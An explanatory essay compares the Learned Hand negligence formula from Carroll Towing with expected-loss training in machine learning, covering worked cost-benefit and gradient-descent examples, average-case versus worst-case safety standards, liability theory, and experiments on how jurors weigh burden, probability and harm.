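# The Learned Hand negligence formula and expected-loss training

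## What are the Hand formula and expected-loss training?

The Hand formula is a negligence test in American accident law, named after Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York who set it out in a 1947 opinion. Under the formula, a person who omits a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it would have been less than the expected harm it would have prevented, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Expected-loss training is the usual way to build a machine-learning model. A program scores the model's errors on many examples and gradually adjusts the model to lower the average score. Both methods weigh harms by size and probability. A safety researcher would compare them because lawyers have argued for decades about when that weighing is good enough, a question AI developers now face too.

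### The sinking of the Anna C

Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Courts judge it by the risk at the time rather than the outcome, so a bad accident does not by itself prove negligence. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American accident law, names three main considerations: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions against it (reprinted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter of an open casebook). All three go back to Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947).

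In January 1944 the barge Anna C lay off Pier 52 on the Manhattan side of the North River, loaded with flour that belonged to the United States government. The Conners Marine Company owned the barge and had chartered it to the Pennsylvania Railroad, along with the services of a bargee, an attendant for the barge, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. Five more barges lay on its river side, and only the Anna C's lines held the row to the pier.

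On January 4 a tug, the Carroll, came to pull a different barge out of the next row. The Carroll Towing Company owned the tug, but the Grace Line had chartered it and put its own "harbormaster" on board. The harbormaster and a deckhand went onto the barges, readjusted the Anna C's lines until they were satisfied, and threw off a rope that joined the two rows. The tug had backed away about seventy-five feet when the Anna C's lines failed. Wind and tide carried all six barges downriver until the Anna C struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. At about 2:15 p.m. the barge tipped over, lost the flour and sank. Two tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee had left at five o'clock the previous afternoon, 21 hours before the barges broke loose, and the court treated the story he later made up as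 evidence that he had no excuse.

The men from the tug had clearly been careless, but the parties disputed whether Conners should bear part of the loss of its own barge. Hand considered the collision damage and the sinking damage separately. If the bargee had been aboard, he could not have prevented the collision, because the deckhand and the harbormaster would have ignored any protest about the lines. But he would have gone below, found the hole and called the tugs, which would have prevented the sinking. So Conners could recover the collision damage in full, and its share of the sinking damage depended on whether leaving the barge unattended was careless.

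Hand reviewed a century of rulings on absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought there could be none, because the owner's duty depends on three things that change with the place and the weather: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). He wrote that liability depends on whether B is less than L multiplied by P. The danger is greater when a storm is gathering or when tugs keep shifting barges in a crowded harbor. Conners failed the test on the facts of that January afternoon and had to bear a third of the sinking damage, as did the Carroll Company and the Grace Line.

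Hand made little use of his own formula. He put no numbers on B, P or L, and he could hardly have done so with confidence. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, went back to the record and could establish that raising the barge cost $2,000, that the flour was valuable and that the collision damage was small compared with the sinking damage. Beyond that, they write, one has to guess. Hand took the negligence of the tug's crew for granted and applied the formula, indirectly, to Conners, the owner of the damaged barge. The formula as he stated it concerns the danger that a drifting barge poses to *other* vessels. He extended it to Conners's care of its own barge by reasoning that an owner who would be liable to others for a lapse must accept reduced damages when the same lapse injures the owner.

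The holding was also narrow. The Second Circuit decided only that, in a harbor crowded with wartime traffic, Conners should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being absent. Hand wrote that a bargee must not be confined to the barge, and the court left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, suggesting that local custom might settle the point.

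He also gave no moral reason for the test. The *California Law Review* article *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* points out that two quite different reasons would fit. Perhaps the owner did wrong by wasting resources, since the precaution was cheaper than the harm it would have averted. Or perhaps the owner did wrong by counting its own convenience for more than its neighbors' safety. The first reading became the famous one after the legal scholar Richard Posner's article *A Theory of Negligence*, and it turned one paragraph about a barge into a general theory of accident law. (How closely judges and jurors follow that theory is a separate matter.)

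### What B, P and L measure

B is the burden of taking the precaution, including money, time, inconvenience and any benefit given up, such as the bargee's evenings ashore. L is the size of the harm if it occurs.

P needs more care. Hand defined it as the probability that the barge would break away, yet by his own account the Anna C would have broken away whether or not the bargee was aboard. On that reading the precaution had no effect on P at all. What the bargee would have changed was the chance that a damaged barge went to the bottom. For the comparison to make sense, P has to be the amount by which the precaution *lowers* the probability of the harm in question. Writing P₀ for the probability without the precaution and P₁ for the probability with it, leaving the precaution out is negligent if

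B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

Suppose a $100 precaution cuts the chance of a $50,000 loss from 0.6% to 0.1%. That reduction of half a percentage point saves $250 in expectation, which is more than the precaution costs, so omitting it is negligent. If the loss were only $10,000, the precaution would save $50 in expectation, and omitting it would not be negligent, even if the accident then happened.

The precaution breaks even at a loss of $20,000, and just below that the two readings of P lead to different verdicts. If the loss is $18,000, someone who multiplies it by the whole original risk of 0.6% gets $108 and concludes that omitting the precaution was negligent. But the precaution would have left a 0.1% risk in place, so it would have saved only $90 in expected losses, which is less than its $100 cost.

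The reduction also depends on what others do. Feldman and Kim imagine an accident with a 10% chance of happening and a loss of $1,000. The injurer can eliminate the risk for $60, and the victim can halve it for $40. If neither does anything, both are negligent, because the injurer could have spent $60 to reduce the expected loss by $100, and the victim could have spent $40 to reduce it by $50. But if the victim has already spent the $40, only $50 of expected loss remains, so the injurer's $60 precaution is no longer worthwhile and an injurer who does nothing is not negligent.

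A court could instead hold each party to the care that would be best if the other party also behaved as it should. In this example the cheapest arrangement is for the injurer to spend $60 and the victim nothing, so the victim would never be negligent. Modern economic models of accident law usually work this way. Feldman and Kim argue that Hand did not, and they seem to be right, because under the modern version a court could not have found both sides negligent for the sinking, as Hand did. He expected a barge owner to allow for how tug crews actually behaved in a busy harbor, including the careless ones.

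### Loss functions, expected loss and gradient descent

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training means choosing their values, so the developer needs a way to tell a better choice from a worse one.

A loss function is a rule that gives each output of a model a number for how bad it is. For a model that predicts a quantity, a common choice is the squared error, so missing by 3 gives a loss of 9 and missing by 1 gives a loss of 1. In the first stage of training a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the word that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.7, and if it was one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. People choose these rules, and the loss is not guaranteed to match the harm that an error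 would do in the world.

Expected loss is the average loss over all cases, with each case weighted by its probability. It equals the sum of p(x) × loss(x) over every case x.

Suppose, to invent a very small model, that a ferry is 2 minutes late on three days out of four and 6 minutes late on the fourth. The model has one parameter, w, and its forecast is simply w minutes, every day. With squared error its expected loss is

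0.75 × (w − 2)² + 0.25 × (w − 6)².

If w is 0, the expected loss is 0.75 × 4 plus 0.25 × 36, or 12. Gradient descent is a procedure for reducing this loss. A computer calculates the slope of the expected loss at the current w to find whether raising w would increase or decrease the loss, and how steeply. It then moves w a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In the ferry example, the slope is 2 × (w − 3). If each step subtracts a quarter of the slope from w, the first few steps are as follows.

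| Step | w | Slope | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −6 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −3 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 2.25 | −1.5 | 3.56 |
| 3 | 2.625 | −0.75 | 3.14 |

The steps shrink as the slope flattens, and w approaches 3, where the expected loss is 3 and no small change to w lowers it. With billions of parameters, the computer does the same thing, calculating a slope for each one and adjusting them all at once. For large neural networks, there is no general guarantee that this finds the best values, but in practice it often finds good ones. Some training maximizes an average reward instead of minimizing an average loss, which is equivalent to minimizing the negative of that reward.

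Developers do not know the true probabilities, so they estimate the expected loss by averaging the loss over a sample of cases. Expected-loss training is adjusting a model step by step to lower this average. The estimate can be wrong. If someone records the ferry on four days, there is about a 32% chance that all four are 2-minute days. Training on those four would bring w to 2 and the sample loss to zero, but the true expected loss would be 4, which is higher than at w = 3. More data makes such errors less likely, but the rarer a case is, the more data it takes to find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on predicting rare failures of neural networks, has a rule that its own methods must never assume a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs.

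### Average-case standards, worst-case standards and catastrophe

The ferry model's expected loss is lowest at w = 3, but the model is still wrong every day, by one minute on ordinary days and by three on late days, when its loss is 9. Whether these errors are acceptable depends on the standard used to judge them.

An average-case standard requires a system to do well on average over the cases it is likely to meet. By that standard, w = 3 is the best choice. A worst-case standard requires a system never to do worse than a stated limit on any case in a stated set. If the limit is a loss of 5 and the set contains both kinds of day, w = 3 fails, but w = 4 passes because its loss is 4 every day. Choosing w = 4 raises the average loss from 3 to 4. The worst-case guarantee also does not cover days outside the set, such as a day when the ferry is 20 minutes late.

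Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that mainstream AI research uses the first kind of standard and that safety research needs something much closer to the second. Most of the field would consider a 99.9% success rate excellent, but for a safety claim the 0.1% that failed is the interesting part. Navaie draws a comparison with commercial aviation, where designers aim to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. That target is still weaker than a worst-case standard, because it limits the chance of a disaster without ruling one out.

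The choice of standard matters most when some errors are catastrophes, meaning harms so large and irreversible that later good performance cannot make up for them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, describes the opposite situation, in which a small number of decisions can't matter much. An average-case standard is enough there, because if the system starts to behave badly, its developers can collect new data and retrain it, and the losses in the meantime are tolerable. Christiano requires that the largest possible loss from any one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, be small compared with everything at stake. For example, a system that can lose at most $100 per decision and makes 1,000 decisions between retrainings can lose at most $100,000 before anyone corrects it, which a large company could absorb. A system that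 could do irreparable damage with one decision fails this condition however often its developers retrain it.

Researchers define catastrophe in different ways. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls a behavior catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, which is simple but requires someone to decide which behaviors qualify. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, instead propose a scale. It runs from the value of the future if nobody deploys the AI system down to the value of a future that has no relation to human preferences, roughly a world that has lost the benefits of past human effort. The closer a system's performance falls to the lower end, the more catastrophic it is. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things only slightly worse than if nobody had deployed it, so the harm is not catastrophic.

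On this scale, though, performance is itself an expected value. If the scale ran from 0 to 100, for example, a system that was certain to lower the world by one point would score 99. A system with a 99% chance of leaving the world at 100 and a 1% chance of taking it to zero would also score 99.

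## How far are they the same calculation?

The Hand formula and expected-loss training both treat a guaranteed loss of $100 and a 1% chance of losing $10,000 as equally bad. For one common kind of machine-learning decision, the two calculations are exactly the same.

### The threshold B/L

Under the formula B < P × L, omitting a precaution that would remove a risk entirely is negligent if P is greater than B/L. For a $100 precaution against a $50,000 loss, that threshold is 0.2%, so a careful person would take the precaution at a risk of 0.3% and could skip it at 0.1%.

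The same threshold appears in the theory of classifiers, models that sort cases into classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate card payments. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) considers classifiers whose errors have unequal costs. Such a classifier should pick the class with the lowest expected cost, even if another class is more probable. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose the whole amount if it approved the payment and the payment were fraudulent.

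A precaution fits this form if we imagine a classifier that predicts whether an accident is coming and assume that the precaution always works. There are then four possible costs, one for each combination of prediction and outcome.

| | No accident coming | Accident coming |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | L |
| Take the precaution | B | B |

Elkan's formula sets the threshold at the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, with each cost measured against the right decision in the same situation. A false alarm costs B more than doing nothing, and a miss costs L − B more than taking the precaution, so the threshold is B / (B + L − B), or B/L. If the precaution sometimes fails, the threshold is higher. The earlier $100 precaution, which cut a risk from 0.6% to 0.1%, stops five accidents in six, so its threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.24%.

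A classifier has to be made to use this threshold because, as Elkan notes, standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of one half. When accidents are rare, a model can be very accurate by never predicting one. C4.5, a widely used program for building decision trees, often simplifies its tree until it puts every case in the common class, which is useless if missing a rare case causes a large loss.

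One remedy is to give each accident in the training data more weight than each uneventful case, 499 times as much in the $50,000 example. Elkan proved the general formula for this reweighting but argued that it has little effect on some standard methods. Elkan recommended training the classifier to estimate probabilities and applying the threshold afterward. Training then only estimates P, and the step that resembles the Hand formula comes later, when someone uses the estimate to make a decision.

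### How much care to take

Many precautions come in amounts, so the decision is how much to take. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, gives the example of fire extinguishers in an apartment building, where the owner can compare the cost of each additional one with the extra harm it would prevent. Economists write x for the amount spent on care and p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of care. In Shavell (2005), *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, the best level of care is the one that minimizes

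x + p(x) × L,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains.

Suppose a job carries a 10% chance of a $10,000 accident if the firm takes no care, and each dollar spent on care cuts the remaining risk by about 1%. If the firm spends x dollars on care, the probability of an accident is p(x) = 0.1 × e^(−0.01x).

| Care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Total cost | Harm prevented per extra dollar |
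|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10.00 |
| $100 | 3.7% | $368 | $468 | $3.68 |
| $200 | 1.4% | $135 | $335 | $1.35 |
| $230 | 1.0% | $100 | $330 | $1.00 |
| $300 | 0.5% | $50 | $350 | $0.50 |

The firm should stop spending at about $230, where one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm. Gradient descent on the total cost converges to the same amount. If x is the firm's spending in dollars, the slope is 1 − 10 × e^(−0.01x), which is zero when x is 100 times the natural logarithm of 10, or about $230. If each step subtracts ten times the slope from x, x goes from zero to $90, then to about $121 and $141, and continues to rise more slowly toward $230.

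This agreement follows from the definitions, provided that the loss function counts the cost of care as well as the harm, and that somebody knows p(x). Shavell also assumes that each dollar of care reduces expected harm by less than the one before, so the sum of care costs and expected harm has only one minimum.

Some precautions are worth taking only in combination. Pandya imagines a railroad whose trains set fire to crops. Spark arresters would cost $50,000 a year and prevent $40,000 of expected damage, and a water tank would cost $15,000 and prevent $12,500. Neither is worth its cost alone, but together they would prevent $89,500 of damage for $65,000. A court that tested each precaution separately would require neither. Gradient descent can stall for a similar reason, when no small change to the model's parameters would improve the result but a large one would.

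Testing too large a unit causes the opposite problem. Fennell (2018), in *Accidents and Aggregates*, describes a cricket club that could have built an eight-foot fence for $1,000 and prevented $1,200 of expected harm, so the whole fence passes the test. But the first six feet would cost $800 and prevent $1,100 of the harm, so the last two feet would cost $200 and prevent only $100. By the marginal calculation, the club should have built only six feet. That fence would not have stopped a ball that flew out at seven feet ten inches, so the club would owe nothing to the person the ball hit. Fennell eventually rejects that result, because a rule of zero liability for everything beyond due care distorts people's choices when they are uncertain.

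### Who bears the remaining $100

After the firm spends $230 on care, the job still has a 1% risk of an accident, and the expected harm is $100. A loss function that measures harm includes that $100. So does strict liability, because the firm pays for any accident it causes. Under negligence, a firm that has spent the $230 owes nothing if an accident happens, and the victim bears the loss.

The firm takes the same care under strict liability and negligence, as the economist John Brown first proved in 1973. Under strict liability, the firm's own costs are x + p(x) × L, so it spends $230, the amount that minimizes them. Under negligence, it owes nothing for accidents if it spends $230. If it spends only $200, it must pay for accidents, which brings its expected costs to $335. Spending more than $230 gains it nothing.

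Negligence and strict liability differ in how often the firm takes the job, as Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose a job is worth $280 to the firm before it pays $230 for care. Under negligence the firm keeps the remaining $50, so it takes the job, even though the job exposes other people to $100 of expected harm and causes a net loss of $50. Under strict liability the firm would also pay for that harm, which would raise its costs to $330, and it would turn the job down. Shavell's own example is drivers, who owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit if they take due care, and so will go for a drive on a whim without considering the risk to others. If the drivers run taxis, their fares don't cover the pedestrians' losses, so passengers take too many rides.

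In principle, a court could treat an unnecessary trip as a failure of care. Courts seldom do, perhaps because they would struggle to find out how much someone drove, let alone how much driving was worthwhile. Shavell shows that when courts don't judge whether trips were necessary, the best standard of care for a negligence rule is, under fairly weak assumptions, stricter than the one that minimizes cost per trip. The stricter standard makes each trip safer, and its extra burden discourages some trips.

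In a broader criticism of the Hand formula, Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that even a court that applied the formula perfectly would let people impose reasonable risks on strangers without compensating them. People would then have too little reason to choose a safer way of doing the same thing, such as driving a compact car instead of an SUV. Followed literally, the formula would require more care from the SUV driver, but whether that is enough depends on how quickly care reduces risk.

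With the exponential curve in the firm's example, it is exactly enough. If the possible loss rises from $10,000 to $100,000, the best level of care rises to about $461 and the risk falls to 0.1%. The remaining expected harm is still $100, so strangers are no worse off. Weil contrasts this with a curve on which extra care becomes less effective much sooner, P = (1 + B/$100)^(−1/2). On that curve, the formula first requires $100 of care when the possible injury reaches about $341, and $241 of expected harm remains. By the time it requires $1,000 of care, the possible injury is about $6,795 and the remaining harm is $2,049. Someone who chooses the more dangerous activity pays less than a third of the added cost, and strangers bear the rest. Weil grants that this particular curve may be unrealistic. But real curves vary, so nobody can count on an exponential one, and the difference grows with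 the size of the possible loss.

Negligence can also lead to too little activity. Weil gives an example from David Gilo and Ehud Guttel, in which a factory can stop its pollution by raising its smokestack for $120. At low output, the factory earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm, so it need not raise the smokestack. At high output, it would earn $1,100 and do $130 of harm, so it would have to raise the smokestack and would keep only $980. The owner therefore keeps output low, even though society as a whole would gain $980 from high output with the taller smokestack and gains only $890 from low output without it.

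Strict liability has a matching weakness when victims can also affect the risk. If drivers pay for every accident, pedestrians who take due care have no reason to walk less in dangerous places. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the two sides' care and the harm done can lead both sides to the right level of activity, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. Weil therefore keeps the Hand formula for people who deal with each other voluntarily, such as buyers and sellers. For strangers who were both careful, Weil would divide the loss according to how far each was responsible for the risk. American courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and also require that the activity be uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) opposes the second requirement.

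A loss function that measures harm is closer to strict liability than to negligence, because it counts every harm however careful the model was. A court applying strict liability needs to know the harm but does not have to work out the best level of care, as it would under negligence. Similarly, a developer can score a model's errors without knowing what the best model would be. But strict liability compensates the victim, and nobody receives money when a training program records a loss. A closer legal match is a scheme Shavell mentions that would give both sides the right incentives, in which injurers pay the state for the harm they cause and victims bear their own losses.

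Expected-loss training resembles strict liability, except that it doesn't account for how often the activity is done. Expected loss is an average per case, so it stays the same if a developer uses the model on twice as many cases, although the total harm doubles. In Shavell's model, the social goal is to maximize the benefit of the activity minus n × (x + p(x) × L), where n is the number of times someone does it. Expected-loss training covers only the part in parentheses. It can make a model more careful each time it runs, but someone else must decide how often to run it, and that person may have no reason to take the harm into account.

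### One lapse in a million operations

Suppose a surgeon leaves a sponge inside one patient in a million. Fennell uses this example, from a casebook by Ward Farnsworth and Mark Grady, to show how much it matters how many operations a court examines. The patient's lawyer will point to one untaken precaution, a check for sponges at the end of that operation. The check would have taken a moment and prevented a serious injury, so the surgeon looks negligent however well the other 999,999 operations went. But if the injury costs $500,000, the surgeon's expected loss averages 50 cents per operation, and a hospital might be unable to reduce that at a reasonable cost.

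Both calculations can be right, because the court is considering the burden of one check for sponges, while the hospital is considering the burden of never missing one. Grady argues that consistent performance is a greater burden than the sum of the individual checks. Anyone can check once, but people can't remember to do it a million times in a row.

Now suppose the hospital buys a machine that counts sponges and also fails once in a million operations. Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat, whose work Fennell discusses, expect courts to consider whether the manufacturer could have made a more reliable machine at reasonable cost. If it could not, it is not liable. The same error rate then leads to liability for a surgeon but not for the manufacturer, so hospitals may buy machines even where surgeons offer better value. Fennell's explanation is that engineers can measure a machine's whole record,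 whereas jurors see one moment of a person's conduct and cannot tell whether it was typical.

Cooter and Porat would let defendants show that a lapse was unusual for them. Grady doubts this is practical, because courts would have to hear character evidence that defendants could easily slant in their favor. Fennell finds some merit in the present rule. People who drive more have more lapses, so liability for lapses works like a tax on driving and makes them pay some of what negligence law otherwise fails to charge them.

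Designers of self-driving cars can hardly avoid thinking in averages. In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) point out that such a car must choose thousands of times a day where to change lanes or how closely to follow another vehicle, and that each choice carries some chance of injuring someone. The designers have to weigh those chances in advance. A small change in how much room the car gives cyclists may have little effect on one trip but a large effect across a whole fleet.

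An average can also offset one person's loss with other people's gains. The Hand formula does this too on its usual reading, which adds up burdens and losses across everyone affected. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* would instead start by comparing the highest burden on any one person with the highest expected loss to any one person. Suppose a precaution would cost each of 1,000 residents $1 and save one neighbor an expected loss of $500. The usual formula does not require it, because the total burden is $1,000. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* would compare $1 with $500, which favors the precaution. An ordinary loss function adds up the losses, so it would give the same result as the usual formula.

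### Verdicts and gradual adjustment

A training program adjusts a model by degrees and can do so before anyone relies on it, while a court acts after an accident and has to find the defendant either negligent or not. Fennell compares the court's decision to turning every shade of gray in a photograph into either black or white.

A yes-or-no verdict can make the injurer's costs jump. In the firm's example, spending slightly less than $230 on care results in an expected total of about $330, because the firm must also pay for accidents, while spending the full $230 results in a total of $230. The jump disappears if courts charge a careless firm only for the harm that its carelessness added. A firm that spends $200 leaves $135 of expected harm, but $100 of that would have remained even with due care, so it owes $35 on average and its total is $235. Below the legal standard, the firm's costs now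 equal the training objective minus a constant $100. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the slope, so gradient descent on the firm's costs would take the same path to spending $230.

Mistakes by courts do more damage than random errors in a training loss. Weil considers a $900 precaution that would reduce the chance of a $100,000 injury by one percentage point. It saves $1,000 in expectation, so a firm should take it. But a selfish firm will take it only if it thinks a court is more than 90% likely to hold it liable after an accident, and few courts are that accurate. Large errors therefore lead to too little care. Small errors can lead to too much care, because a firm that is unsure how much care a court will require can spend a little extra to reduce its chance of being held liable. These distortions arise even if courts err equally often in both directions. Random errors in a training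 loss leave the expected loss unchanged if they average to zero whatever the model does.

The difference in timing matters less for a firm that plans ahead. *Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) applies the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's idea of the "bad man", who cares nothing for ethical rules, to robot makers. Such a firm, seeking to maximize profit, would estimate its future damages before building anything and design its product to keep the total cost down. That is an expected-loss calculation, but it covers only the harm the firm expects to pay for, and a firm with few assets may not be able to pay for much.

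### Loss functions that do not measure harm

The comparison so far has assumed that the loss function measures harm, but often it does not. Under the next-word loss used to train language models, a mistaken number in a drug dose can count the same as a mistaken adjective in a poem. That loss also doesn't include a burden to weigh against the error. Minimizing this loss is still expected-loss training, but it has little to do with the Hand formula.

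Even when developers try to measure costs, they can get them wrong. Elkan examined a table of costs that came with a well-known set of data on German loan applicants. It put the cost of lending to someone who defaults at 5, of refusing a good customer at 1, and of refusing a bad customer at 0. But the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two refusals must have the same cost. The table had counted a lost profit as a cost in one case and measured the others from a different starting point. (The precaution table passes this test, because B is the same in both columns.)

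Courts face a similar difficulty because they must put a dollar value on injuries before awarding damages. Weil argues that an efficiency calculation can in principle include anything people would trade something else for, but accepts that courts often cannot measure it. Lemley and Casey observe that the designers of a self-driving car must specify how it should value different kinds of harm to different people. Someone has to choose L in both settings, though a developer usually does so before there is a victim, whereas a judge or jury does so after hearing from one.

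### Other comparisons of law with machine learning

Grant and Wischik (2020), in *On the path to AI*, compare law and machine learning on quite different grounds. They start from an 1897 speech in which Holmes described law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact." On this view, a lawyer predicts decisions from patterns in past experience and cannot simply deduce them from axioms. Grant and Wischik see the same change in computing, where programmers used to write out every step and now train models to find patterns in data.

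Their analogy concerns prediction, so it would hold even if courts never balanced B against P × L. A model could learn to predict verdicts based on custom, sympathy or anything else that left a pattern. The likeness between the Hand formula and expected loss is an algebraic one about how to weigh harms. The B/L threshold, the $230 of care and the fact that an average does not depend on the number of cases all follow from the definitions and the stated assumptions. How courts treat a surgeon's lapse and what developers put into a loss function are questions of fact.

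In *The Reasonableness Machine*, Sheppard (2021) considers how a computer might apply the legal test of what a reasonably prudent person would do. The Hand formula is one of five readings of that test in the article. Another equates reasonable conduct with average conduct, and others rely on social convention or morality. Sheppard expects people who want to automate the test to be drawn to formulaic readings, even fringe ones, because they are easier to turn into code. Better technology might later make the mainstream readings practical. But whichever reading it used, the machine would replace the jurors who now apply the test, and Sheppard thinks that would harm democracy.

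## Do judges and jurors weigh harm this way, and is it fair to?

In American negligence trials, jurors usually decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and judges almost never tell them about the Hand formula. The formula's best-known supporters think this makes little difference, because people weigh the burden of precautions against the risks without being told to. Critics think judges and jurors mostly decide in some other way and are right to do so.

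### The formula in judges' opinions

Posner argued in *A Theory of Negligence* (1972) that the basic structure of negligence law fits an economic theory. In *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (1987), William Landes and Posner wrote that Hand had merely spelled out what judges had always meant by negligence. On their account, judges can follow the formula without mentioning it, since people can reason economically without realizing it.

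Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, quotes this claim to reject it. Hand was a federal judge for more than five decades, but he referred to a test of this kind in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949. None of his colleagues on the Second Circuit ever mentioned it. In the 55 years to July 2002, other courts cited *Carroll Towing* about 150 times, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the formula. Federal appeals courts made 57 of these citations, including 25 by the Seventh Circuit after Posner became a judge there. Posner and a like-minded colleague, Frank Easterbrook, wrote almost all of those 25.

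Hand's own court soon reached opposite results on similar facts. In 1948 it excused the owner of a scow, a kind of barge, that sank after ice tore a hole in it while its bargee was away for several hours. The court did not weigh costs against risks, and Hand joined the opinion. A year later it excused a railroad whose unattended float, a vessel for carrying railroad cars, had broken loose in wartime much as the Anna C did. The judge pointed out that floats have no living quarters and by custom carry no attendant.

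Wright thinks that this difference is tiny and that an appeal to custom begs the question. An economist could reply that B was higher because it costs more to keep someone aboard a vessel with no living quarters. The reply is hard to refute, but that is a weakness in the economic account, because a determined reader can make almost any verdict look efficient if nobody puts numbers on B, P and L.

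Some courts do weigh costs openly. Jaeger's 2025 *Yale Law Journal* article, *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, describes a company that sued its bank over forged checks. The bank examined the signatures on only a small random sample of checks. Examining every check would have cost about $125,000 more a year and prevented little or no additional loss. The company argued that the bank's savings were irrelevant, but the court disagreed and ruled for the bank. But the legal historian Gary Schwartz studied nineteenth-century opinions from New Hampshire and California and found no case in which monetary cost alone excused a missing precaution.

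Keating (2015) says in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?* that the formula is easy to find in appellate opinions, by name or in substance. This conflicts with Wright's conclusion partly because Wright wants to see judges add up everyone's costs and benefits, while for Keating it is enough that a judge considers how likely a harm was, how serious it would be and how hard it was to avoid.

Hand seems to have meant something closer to Keating's version. He wrote in 1940 that deciding on due care involves a choice between "incommensurables", which is why the law leaves it to a jury. In 1949 he called attempts to quantify the three factors "illusory", and useful at most for drawing attention to the factor that might settle a case. Judges' opinions provide fairly good evidence that the three factors matter, but much weaker evidence that judges multiply and add them.

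### Jaeger's experiments on jurors

A judge typically tells jurors to ask what a reasonable person would have done and explains little more. So the claim that jurors apply the formula anyway is a psychological claim that researchers can test.

Jaeger tested the Hand formula against a rival view, which draws on Immanuel Kant's philosophy, that people act unreasonably if they expose others to a significant risk without their consent. In the strongest versions of this view, the cost of avoiding the risk is irrelevant.

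Across five experiments, 1,046 American adults recruited online each read one short case and rated, from 1 to 8, how strongly they agreed that the defendant was negligent. Every case gave B, P and L in plain language. Jaeger chose the numbers so that the low value of B was less than P × L, and the high value was more, for every combination of P and L. Only B would therefore affect the verdict of someone applying the formula. If ratings rose with P or L, participants were giving the risk more weight than the formula does.

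In the first experiment, 214 participants judged a farmer, Dylan, who chose the cheaper and riskier of two farming methods. A landslide then destroyed a barn that belonged to Pat, the neighbor downhill. The safer method cost either $6 or $100,000 more and would have removed a landslide risk of either 0.2% or 20%. The barn was worth either $4,000 or $400,000, so the expected loss ranged from $8 to $80,000. Participants judged Dylan more harshly when the extra cost of safety was low and when the landslide was likely. The value of the barn made almost no difference.

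Many answers differed greatly from the formula's. In one version, Dylan would have had to spend $100,000 to avert a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of $800. Even so, 44% of participants found Dylan negligent for not spending it.

The second experiment (199 participants) used a case loosely based on *Bolton v Stone*, an English decision about a stray cricket ball. Danny built a cricket field without safety netting beside a park, and a ball injured someone there. The netting would have cost $4 or $14,400 (B), the chance of an injury over three years was 1% or 40% (P), and compensating the injury would cost $600 or $24,000 (L). This time B, P and L all affected the ratings. But when the netting cost $14,400 and would have prevented only $6 of expected harm, 69% of participants still found Danny negligent.

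In the third experiment (209 participants), Jaeger replaced Danny with a company that ran a cricket club. This time, only P had a significant effect on the ratings. The missing effect of B could be due to chance, but earlier research found that people hold companies to a higher standard than individuals, so participants may have been less willing to excuse a company for saving money.

In these three experiments B varied by a factor of thousands and P by a factor of 100 or less, which made their effects hard to compare. The fourth experiment (215 participants) used the two farmers again and varied both B and P by a factor of 100. The safer method cost $90 or $9,000 more, and the landslide risk was 0.6% or 60%. The barn was worth $22,500 when the risk was low and $10,000 when it was high, so the expected loss was $135 or $6,000. Both B and P mattered. P appeared to matter more, but the difference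 was not statistically significant.

Perhaps participants relied on P because they could not or would not do the multiplication. To test this, Jaeger reran the fourth experiment with 209 new participants, did the arithmetic for them, and told them which method cost-benefit analysis favored. P still affected their ratings. The average rating was 4.08 when safety was expensive and the risk was low, and at least 5.82 in every other version. That includes the version in which participants were told that Dylan had made the right choice by cost-benefit analysis but the risk was 60%.

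| Experiment | Low B → high B | Low P → high P | Low L → high L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Farmer | 5.95 → 4.35 | 4.67 → 5.63 | 5.14 → 5.16 (not significant) |
| 2. Cricket, individual | 7.00 → 6.17 | 6.35 → 6.82 | 6.21 → 6.96 |
| 3. Cricket, company | Not significant | 6.47 → 7.16 | Not significant |
| 4. Farmer, new numbers | 5.51 → 4.72 | 4.41 → 5.82 | Not tested separately |
| 5. Farmer, arithmetic supplied | 6.26 → 4.95 | 5.13 → 6.07 | Not tested separately |

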